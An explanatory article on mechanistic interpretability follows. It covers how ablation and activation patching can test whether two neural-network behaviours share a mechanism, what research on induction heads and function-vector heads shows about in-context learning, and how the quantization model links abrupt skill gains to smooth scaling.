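# Whether different behaviours of neural networks share one mechanism, and how to test it

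## What does it mean for two behaviours to have one mechanism?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of values that are learned from data rather than set by a programmer, so nobody knows in advance how a trained network does what it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by tracing which internal parts of a trained network produce which behaviour. A behaviour here is anything a network does that an observer can measure from its inputs and outputs, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence or giving harmful advice.

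Researchers have found and named many neural network behaviours, mostly one at a time. Some turn out to have a common source inside the network, while others only appear in the same models or at the same point in training. Repairing a mechanism that two behaviours share changes both, whereas repairing one of two behaviours with separate mechanisms may leave the other unchanged.

Philosophers of science now broadly accept a minimal definition of "mechanism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). A mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions, in the right organisation, are responsible for some phenomenon. On this definition, every mechanism is the mechanism *of* a particular phenomenon and contains only the parts relevant to it. To tell whether two behaviours of a network share a mechanism, a researcher therefore has to find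 the parts that matter to each behaviour and compare the results by some standard of sameness.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its first step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a widely used description of what happens after that. Each token position carries a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. The sum begins with the token's own vector. The network then works through a series of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and in each layer the components take their input from the stream and add their output back into it:

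final stream = token's own vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

The stream is a channel between components and does no computation itself. What a component adds to it stays there unless a later component cancels it. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head might move information from the position of "Colosseum" to the position of "in", where the network produces the next word, and an MLP block might turn information about the landmark into information about its city.

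Nearness in the network is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads in the same layer can therefore write to separate parts of the stream and never affect each other, while heads many layers apart can be tightly connected if the later one reads from exactly the part the earlier one wrote to.

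A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on one task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) draw a circuit as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and whose edges show which components read what others wrote to the residual stream. They treat "circuit" as an operational term, because the circuit a researcher finds depends on the search method and on how much performance it has to recover.

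The standard example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this behaviour with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Name-mover heads supply the right name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong one, "John". The model's accuracy on the task is only 79.7%, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

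### Removing a part and swapping a part

Researchers mainly use two kinds of experiment, ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an uninformative value, such as its average over many prompts. For example, one might set the output of a name-mover head to zero and check whether the model still prefers "Mary". Activation patching replaces a component's activation, the numbers it produces on a given input, with its activation on another input. For example, one might run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of an MLP block, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replace the block's output with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

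That second example comes from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), which uses it to explain why the two experiments test different things. While the model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations represent several facts at once: the text is in English, it is a statement about a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component does harm if the component matters for *any* of these. Patching from the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation changes the language but keeps the landmark. So if one ablation wrecks both factual recall and name copying, the lost component may have contributed to both only by representing that the text was English.

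What patching shows also depends on its direction. Noising copies activations from a run on a corrupted prompt, where the behaviour doesn't occur, into a run on a clean prompt, where it does. This shows what the behaviour needs. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, which shows what is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising picks out the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because a clean copy of its output already contains the result of everything before it. So if two behaviours run through the same late component, restoring that component restores both, whether or not they share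 anything further upstream.

Patching or ablation alone is weak evidence for a circuit. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence combines four results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. Researchers call patching an interchange intervention when they use it to test whether a part carries a specified variable, by predicting in advance how the output should change.

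### Four senses of "the same mechanism"

In the most literal sense, two behaviours share a mechanism if the same attention heads and MLP blocks produce both. Researchers usually measure this by the overlap between the two circuits, but this comparison can mislead. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for the same copying task, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits had visibly different connections, but the team found no reliable evidence that the computations differed. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue called for copying from the prompt and the other for answering from memory. In the six models where ablation had confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, the same tests detected the difference.

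Two behaviours can also share a represented variable, a quantity that the network computes and both behaviours use, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests for this kind of sharing. The researchers located the part of activation space that controls a grammatical choice in one language, then intervened on the same part while the model processed another language. The intervention kept its effect across fifteen languages and four models for number agreement between subject and verb, the gender of pronouns, and sentences in which an object has moved away from its verb. These results show sharing between languages within each phenomenon, but they are not evidence that agreement and pronoun gender share a variable with each other.

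Finding that two behaviours use the same variable does not show which components they share. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that most causal studies of shared syntax intervene on a whole token position, which leaves individual attention heads largely unexplored. It also warns that methods that learn where a variable is located can overfit to their training examples.

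In a looser sense, two behaviours share a mechanism if they use the same algorithm, though quite different parts may run it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a measure of this, called congruity, that doesn't require anyone to write the algorithm down. The method makes variants of each of two models by altering components that play no part in the task, so each variant should still run the original algorithm. It then compares a model's internal vectors with those of its own variant and those of the other model to see which are more similar. If both models run the same algorithm, the model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, and congruity is near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, congruity is 0.

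They calibrated the measure on transformers built from hand-written programs, whose mechanisms were therefore known. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the list and check it, and two look for duplicates by counting. All of the resulting transformers got more than 96% of cases right, so accuracy barely distinguished them. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, the measure agreed with earlier circuit studies, which had found that GPT-2 and Pythia (a family of open models in graded sizes) solve the task differently. Congruity was 0.13 between the families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. By this measure, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model was equivalent to the 2.8-billion one, although larger models need more components for the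 task. Two Pythia models also resembled particular GPT-2 models, which remains unexplained.

Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within one network, which is closer to the question here. The tasks, in GPT-2, were predicting various kinds of next token and identifying parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, no different for articles and prepositions, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, both of which depend heavily on grammar. Because the 0.48 baseline is already far above the 0.13 between model families, the relevant evidence is the difference between kinds of token. Similarity between representations is still weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than an intervention that changes both behaviours.

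In the last sense, two behaviours have one mechanism if they have the same cause in training, such as one kind of document in the data or one pressure in the training objective. Philosophers distinguish an etiological explanation, which gives the causes that led up to something, from a constitutive one, which describes its inner workings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a balloon expands because someone heated it (etiological) and because the gas molecules inside strike its walls with greater force (constitutive). Even when two behaviours have the same cause in training, the finished network can produce them with separate parts.

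### How the senses come apart

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when two *models* have the same circuit and proposes five axes along which they might correspond: what a component does (function), where in the network it sits (position), when in training it appears (development), which other components it works with (relations), and which region of weight space or activation space it occupies (configuration). These axes also help distinguish the senses above. Roughly, components correspond to position, algorithm to function and relations, represented variable to configuration, and training cause to development.

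Trott's test case is the 1-back head, an attention head that attends from each token to the one just before it. He measured these heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random seed. The heads developed very similarly across runs, appearing at around 1,000 training steps, after about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every run of every size accounted for 95% of the variance, although larger models started somewhat earlier and reached higher peaks. The timing must depend on something the runs share, presumably the data, the architecture or the objective. The layer varied more. In the smallest model the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and there was little agreement across sizes. The heads therefore had a common cause in training but formed in different places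 in the network. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not intervene to see what they contribute to predictions, so his data can't show whether they match on the function axis.

One of these axes means something different when we compare two behaviours in a single network. Across models, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives the example of a researcher who finds "noun phrase heads" at positions 1 and 2 of layer 4 in one model, and has no reason to expect them at the same positions after retraining it. Within one network, the number identifies a particular head, so two behaviours can literally use the same head.

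Trott considers the objection that function alone settles whether two circuits are the same, and answers that function is probably the only axis strictly required, though agreement on the others adds confidence. But two different behaviours do different things at the output by definition, so they can share a function only at some intermediate step. This is a reason to look for variables inside the network.

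These axes still leave some choice about what counts as the same mechanism. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and the next begins, is partly and unavoidably a matter of convention. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, explored the limits of cognitive neuroscience's habit of splitting a psychological category in two as soon as it turns out to have two separate physical bases. For neural networks, the convention is the choice of what "same" means. Once a researcher has chosen a meaning, experiments can decide whether two behaviours share a mechanism in that sense. The most useful claim about two behaviours of one network combines two of the senses, that the same components produce both behaviours and that they do so by carrying a value on which both answers depend.

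### Four reasons why behaviours occur together

Two behaviours may appear at the same point in training, or models strong in one may be strong in the other. One shared mechanism would explain either pattern, but so would at least three other arrangements. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a correlation between A and B fits equally well with A causing B or a third factor causing both. Only interventions can distinguish these cases.

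Both behaviours might need the same general machinery. Any language task requires a network to register word order and keep its residual stream usable, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do little except clear old information out of the stream. Breaking such a part would damage many behaviours at once, but nobody would say that they all had one mechanism.

One behaviour might instead be a step in the other. A network asked for the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands may first work out the country. Anything that improves or worsens its naming of countries then also affects its naming of capitals, but not the reverse.

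The remaining possibility is that the network learned two separate things from the same data. For example, a network trained on courteous, correctly spelled letters would learn courtesy and spelling together. It would show both behaviours or neither, even with no component that produced both.

Real cases can be mixtures. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that language models use three mechanisms to recall which items in a prompt belong together, although this looks like one behaviour. It uses pairs of inputs for which each of the three candidate mechanisms predicts a different output after an interchange intervention, so one experiment can tell them apart. The same approach works for the four explanations above, and very small networks are enough to show how.

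### A worked example with invented networks

The four networks below are hypothetical. Each takes a prompt and produces two numbers, yA for behaviour A and yB for behaviour B. A positive number means yes, a negative number means no, and zero means the behaviour has failed.

In network 1, the two behaviours have one mechanism because both outputs depend on a single unit h, which is either +1 or −1. The outputs are yA = 2h and yB = 3h, so a prompt with h = +1 gives yA = 2 and yB = 3.

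Network 2 has general machinery, a unit g that is always 1 and is used for both outputs. Two other units, u and w, are independent of each other and encode the answers as +1 or −1. The outputs are yA = 2gu and yB = 3gw, so on a prompt with u = w = +1 they are again 2 and 3.

Setting h to zero in network 1 reduces both outputs to zero, and so does setting g to zero in network 2. Because the results are exactly the same, an experimenter who only ablates would correctly report in each case that both behaviours depend on the unit, but would not learn whether the unit has anything to do with the answers.

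We can also swap the unit's value instead of deleting it. We run each network on a second prompt where both answers are the opposite, save the unit's value, and put it into the first run. In network 1 the saved value is −1, so the outputs become −2 and −3 and both answers flip. In network 2 the unit g is always 1, so the swap changes nothing and the outputs stay at 2 and 3. Both behaviours in network 2 need g, but g contains no information about either answer.

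Replacing h or g with its average value would also have distinguished these two networks. If yes and no are equally common, h averages zero, so both behaviours in network 1 still fail, while g averages 1, so nothing in network 2 changes. This works only because g never varies. If a part tracked, say, the language of the prompt, averaging or swapping its value might disturb the output even though the part had no bearing on the answer. The second prompt in a swap should therefore differ from the first in the answer and in as little else as possible. Measuring a third, unrelated behaviour also helps. If network 2 had an output yC = 4gv, with v another independent unit, setting g to zero would destroy that behaviour too.

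In network 3, behaviour B is computed from behaviour A's output. A unit a carries +1 or −1, with yA = 2a and yB = 1.5 × yA. Since yB therefore equals 3a, this network matches network 1 on every prompt, and also when one deletes or swaps a. To tell them apart, one has to swap a from +1 to −1 while holding A's output at its original value of 2. B then goes to −3 in network 1, where it depends directly on a, but stays at 3 in network 3, where it depends only on A's output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for this purpose, a form of activation patching in which the new value reaches only one chosen later component. They point out that a direct effect and an effect through an intermediary can look identical under ordinary patching. A simpler check is to set A's output to zero, which leaves B at 3 in network 1 but brings it to 0 in network 3. In a real transformer, "A's output" would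 be the activation of whatever components compute A's answer. One could reasonably say that the behaviours in network 3 share a mechanism up to a point, since B's mechanism contains A's, although damage to B's last step doesn't affect A.

Network 4 has separate mechanisms learned from the same data: yA = 2u and yB = 3w, with no unit in common. The two cues always agreed in the training text, so u = w on every familiar prompt and the outputs rise and fall together, as in network 1. Setting u to zero gives 0 and 3, and swapping u gives −2 and 3. Setting w to zero would leave A intact and eliminate B. Together with the result for u, this is what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. The separation can also be detected from the outputs alone, because network 4 can answer yes to one question and no to the other on a new prompt whose cues conflict, while networks 1 and 3 always give both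 outputs the same sign.

Network 2 differs from the others in what occurs together. Its answers to A and B are independent and disagree on half of its prompts, but the two behaviours succeed together. If g is zero early in training and then climbs to 1, both behaviours appear at the same time, and their training curves would rise together.

Real networks give less tidy results. Some contain backup heads, which take over when an ablation removes the head normally responsible, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. With a backup of that strength, deleting h from network 1 would lower the outputs from 2 and 3 to 1.4 and 2.1, and an experimenter who counted only right and wrong answers would see no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a swap can also fail because the new value may not fit its new context, or because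 the behaviour may depend on a pattern spread over many units. A swap that changes both answers supports a claim only about the prompts tested. For refusal, the example that Joshi and colleagues use, a successful intervention shows that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold on new kinds of prompt.

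The table shows what each explanation predicts for each test. The unit tested is h in network 1, g in network 2, a in network 3 and u in network 4.

| Test | One mechanism (h) | General machinery (g) | A feeds B (a) | Separate mechanisms, same data (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the unit to zero | A and B fail | A and B fail | A and B fail | A fails, B survives |
| Set the unit to zero and measure an unrelated behaviour | It survives | It fails | It survives | It survives |
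| Swap in the unit's value from a prompt with the opposite answers | A and B flip | Neither flips | A and B flip | A flips, B does not |
| Make the same swap with A's output held at its original value | B flips | B does not change | B does not change | B does not change |
| Set only A's output to zero | B survives | B survives | B fails | B survives |
| Give a prompt on which the right answers to A and B differ | At least one answer is wrong | Both can be right | B repeats A's answer and is wrong | Both can be right |

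## Can a circuit inside a model explain how whole models learn from context?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to predict better by using earlier parts of its prompt, while its weights stay the same. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, a capable model continues with "Cairo", although the prompt never names the task. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that a circuit of two attention heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. This is the best-known attempt to explain a large-scale trend by a small mechanism. Later experiments supported the proposal for one measure of in-context learning and counted against it for another.

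### How an induction head works

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

An attention head computes a vector called a query at the current position and a vector called a key at each earlier position. It takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match the query best. Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The circuit then works in two steps:

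1. At the position of "Dursley", a previous-token head in an early layer adds information about the token before it to the residual stream. This position now carries a mark meaning "preceded by Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches this mark. The head therefore attends to the position of "Dursley", copies the identity of the token there, and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

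The second head finds "Dursley" by the token before it. In a standard transformer, no single head can do this, because a key in the first layer depends only on the token at its own position. One-layer models therefore never form induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that the model couldn't rely on phrases it had learned in training. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). This definition doesn't specify how the head does this, so two models can both have induction heads that work differently. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of a second method, in which a head in an earlier layer passes on the position of the current token's earlier occurrence and the induction head attends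 one place further along.

### What changed together during training

Olsson and colleagues wanted a measure of in-context learning that didn't depend on a choice of tasks, so they used the model's loss. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Models usually predict late tokens better than early ones because they have more text to go on, and the score measures this gain:

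in-context learning score = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

The team followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) to about 0.4 and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. The rise happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or 1–2% of the way through training, for the large models, and somewhat earlier for the small ones.

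Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve also had a visible bump during this window, and the models' predictions on a fixed set of 10,000 tokens began to change in a new direction. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

The predictions on individual words closely match what the circuit would produce. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better during this window at finishing the name in "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This error is stronger evidence for the circuit than the improvement, because many mechanisms could improve predictions late in a text, but far fewer would produce this mistake.

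### Moving the timing and removing the heads

To go beyond observation, the team changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With a low s, the key at "Dursley" mostly describes "Mrs", so the circuit's first step no longer needs a previous-token head. As the proposal predicted, one-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. But smeared keys give every head information about the preceding token, so they would also help any other mechanism that needs it.

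Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, as measured by the score. The team considered similar results in small models with MLP blocks only suggestive, since heads and MLP blocks could be producing in-context learning together. It did no ablations on its full-scale models, because the computation needed to remove each head in turn grows faster than the size of the model.

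For large models, the claim that induction heads account for *most* learning from context therefore rested on correlation. Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence "medium", and the evidence for small attention-only models "strong". They had saved only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so they could date events in training only roughly. They also described a rival explanation, that at this point in training the models learn to combine the outputs of different layers. That would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms, and large models have room for more of these other mechanisms.

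To make it plausible that the finding extends to large models, the researchers looked in the 13-billion-parameter model for induction heads that also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the right word in an earlier translation of the same sentence. Another was tested on made-up lists such as "June grape: 1, blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These examples show that the same head can copy repeated text and match abstract patterns, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning such heads provide.

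Even for literal copying, an induction head may not be the most important component. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small open models and compared the damage with the damage from removing random heads. The effect on copying was clear in two Pythia models and one OPT model, but weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head.

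### Heads that represent the task

Copying can't produce "Cairo" in the capitals example, because the word isn't in the prompt. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues had independently found a different mechanism that could. Researchers can extract a vector that represents the task, such as "give the capital", from certain attention heads. Adding this function vector to a model's activations makes the model perform the task without useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

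To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. This is a form of denoising that uses an average instead of a single clean run.

They compared the top 2% of heads on each measure. In seven of the 12 models the two groups shared no heads, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The two properties were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector measure. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some of the heads that carry the task.

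When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without regard to their overlap with function-vector heads, accuracy with ten worked examples fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had reported. They then repeated the test but spared the top function-vector heads. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

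The comparison probably favours function-vector heads somewhat, because the test uses worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers to worked examples, but chose induction heads for where those heads attend in random text. They used different tasks to choose the heads and to test them, which guards against heads that suit only particular tasks. The difference in selection also doesn't explain why induction heads mattered no more than random ones in the larger models.

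Yin and Steinhardt also measured the loss-based score of Olsson and colleagues, which they renamed "token-loss difference". On this score the order was reversed in models above 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had no more effect than removing random heads.

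In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had also behaved like induction heads earlier in training and gradually lost that behaviour, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also considered that these heads might do both jobs, but thought this didn't fit well with the finding that removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour harmed performance. They suggested testing the first conjecture by interfering with induction heads during training.

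### Training a model to copy less

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran an experiment of this kind. Training normally reduces a network's loss on every token, but they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have supplied, meaning any token that had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. This excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss, although the model still read them. They called the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

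More direct methods had failed. Penalising the attention pattern of induction heads led the model to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. Resetting the weights of each induction head as it formed left a 160-million-parameter model with three times as many induction heads as usual. Both failures are a warning against equating a mechanism with one attention pattern, since the model recovered the behaviour in another way.

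They then trained two models of one billion parameters, one normally and one with HAPAX. The HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower. To check that the cause wasn't just less training signal, they trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on the repeated sequences was 93.7% for the normal model, 93.5% for the random-omission model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads at some point put more than 80% of their attention where an induction head would. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and it developed gradually.

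The effect on worked examples depended on whether the answer was in the prompt. The table shows accuracy with five examples on some of the tasks.

| Task | Normal training | HAPAX training |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Pick out a person's name from a sentence | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Singular to plural | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| Present tense to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
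| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Spanish to English | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| Label the sentiment of a sentence | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| The same, when no example has the right label | 2.7% | 36.8% |

The HAPAX model's performance collapsed on the first two tasks, which need copying. It did better than the normal model on all of the next four, which call for a word that isn't in the prompt. A model can often get sentiment right by copying too, because the same few labels recur in the examples. The normal model evidently did this, since its accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the right label was missing. The last row is hard to interpret, though, because if a task has only two labels, every example in that condition carries the wrong one. The row then measures resistance to misleading examples more than learning from them.

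The averages need the same caution. Over all 34 tasks that in principle require a new answer, the normal model scored 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. With the right answer excluded from the examples, they scored 15.1% and 22.1%. Tasks whose answers hardly ever recur give the cleanest comparison. On four linguistic tasks, including plurals and past tenses, the normal model averaged about 30% and the HAPAX model about 40%, whether or not the researchers excluded the answer.

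A stricter version of the training also ignored tokens that merely resembled a copyable one, which left out 52.5% of all tokens and reduced copying by 89%. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the right answer excluded. Either the remaining copying had been helping after all, or the model had lost too much other training signal. Şahin and colleagues favour the second explanation, but they don't report a run that left out equally many tokens at random, which could confirm it.

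Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, still formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them still hurt its performance on tasks that need a new answer. So these heads can form without the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. The experiment doesn't show whether they could form with no induction at all, because one strong prefix-matching head and some copying survived. The main results come from a single run of each kind, but two further runs on different hardware and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

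### Two measures with one name

Researchers use "in-context learning" for both the fall in a model's loss as it gets further into a text and its accuracy on a task when the prompt contains worked examples, often called few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues distinguished the two and chose the fall in loss because it was more general, so their causal evidence concerns that measure. They noted that it doesn't isolate any specific ability.

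The HAPAX model's token-loss difference got worse over training, although the model learned to use worked examples for tasks with new answers about as early as the normal model did. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only tokens that copying couldn't supply. On these tokens the normal model showed no sudden rise, and they found no reliable difference between the two models. The abrupt jump reported in 2022 was therefore mostly a jump in copying. Copying dominates the average because ordinary text is so repetitive, as the 31.7% of omitted tokens shows. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) had already used the score to show that copying stops improving while training loss continues to fall.

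The original results contained hints of this. After the jump, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one had roughly the same score, although the large model predicted tokens better at every position. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score does not measure because it starts at the 50th.

Because the score is a difference, it can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, which gives a score of 0.4. An ablation that raises these losses to 3.3 and 2.7 makes the model worse at both positions but increases the score to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the heads that weren't induction heads increased the score, apparently because the damaged models could still recover some of the lost predictions from context.

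Few-shot accuracy can also come from more than one ability, as the table shows. Even when the answer is new, a model might succeed by imitating the most similar example instead of applying the rule that the examples share. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) separates these possibilities with prompts where copying a similar example gives a different answer from applying the given mappings, and tracks both behaviours through training. The prompts with conflicting cues in network 4 above work the same way.

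An induction circuit can explain much of the fall in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text, and the evidence for this is strongest in small attention-only models. In larger models, it explains few-shot accuracy mainly on tasks that the model can solve by copying.

### Simultaneous appearance as evidence

Olsson and colleagues argued that the sharp jump in the score and the sudden appearance of induction heads were very unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance. That is a good argument that the two are connected in some way, but weak evidence about how. The two did turn out to be closely linked, because the score mostly measures what induction heads do. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about the time the heads appeared in the Pythia models, but in the larger finished models it depended mainly on other heads.

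Two unrelated abilities could also easily appear together in this part of training, because so much develops at once. Trott cites several studies in which specialised circuits begin to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens, and his own 1-back heads fit this pattern. Induction heads form early in models of every size that have at least two layers and several heads, but according to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), it is still unclear when and why they form in natural text.

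Induction and other kinds of learning from context may also be connected through general machinery that both use, and previous-token heads are a plausible candidate. These heads supply the first step of induction, but they also help with tasks such as assembling words from their pieces. Şahin and colleagues found that removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX models depended on them less. Any ability that needs information about the preceding token could therefore begin to work when these heads form, with or without induction.

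Timing is more useful for ruling out causes than for confirming them. A component can't have caused a behaviour to first appear if it formed afterwards. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise around step 1,000, long before function-vector heads became strong, so those heads probably don't explain the early rise. Induction may have contributed to it, and function-vector heads may have taken over as training continued. The dates are approximate because Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints, and a head can have a small effect before it scores highly.

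Stronger evidence requires changing the course of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI should be able to predict how a property will develop, intervene while it develops, and eventually design training to produce it. To test whether two phenomena share a mechanism, a researcher can hasten, delay or suppress one and see whether the other changes too. Smeared keys shifted both induction heads and the loss-based score. Under HAPAX, most of the induction heads disappeared, but models still developed the ability to infer a new answer from worked examples.

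## Can sudden jumps and smooth improvement have the same cause?

As language models get larger, their average loss on new text falls smoothly, but individual abilities can appear abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. These jumps appear between finished models of different sizes, whereas the jump linked to induction heads happened while each model was training.

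The smooth part roughly follows a power law. If N is the number of parameters (the values a network learns), then

L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^(−a)

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain at any size, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls as size increases.

### Skills that arrive whole

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is an average over a great many small jumps. They assumed that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or "quanta", such as a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed skills first. The frequencies themselves follow a power law, so that skill number k helps with a share of tokens

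p(k) ∝ k^(−(a+1))

Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that every skill reduces the loss on its own tokens by the same amount. After a network has learned n skills, the reducible loss is whatever the missing skills would have saved:

L(n) − L∞ ∝ p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ≈ constant × n^(−a)

The last step replaces the sum with an integral of k^(−(a+1)) from n to infinity, which equals n^(−a)/a.

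With a = 1, skill k is needed in proportion to 1/k², so the tenth skill is needed a hundredth as often as the first. Once the network has learned ten skills, 5.8% of the original reducible loss remains, and after 100 skills, 0.60% remains, so learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. The network learns the hundredth skill all at once, but this removes only about 0.006% of the original loss, far too little to show up as a step in the average loss. A researcher would see the jump only by testing that skill separately.

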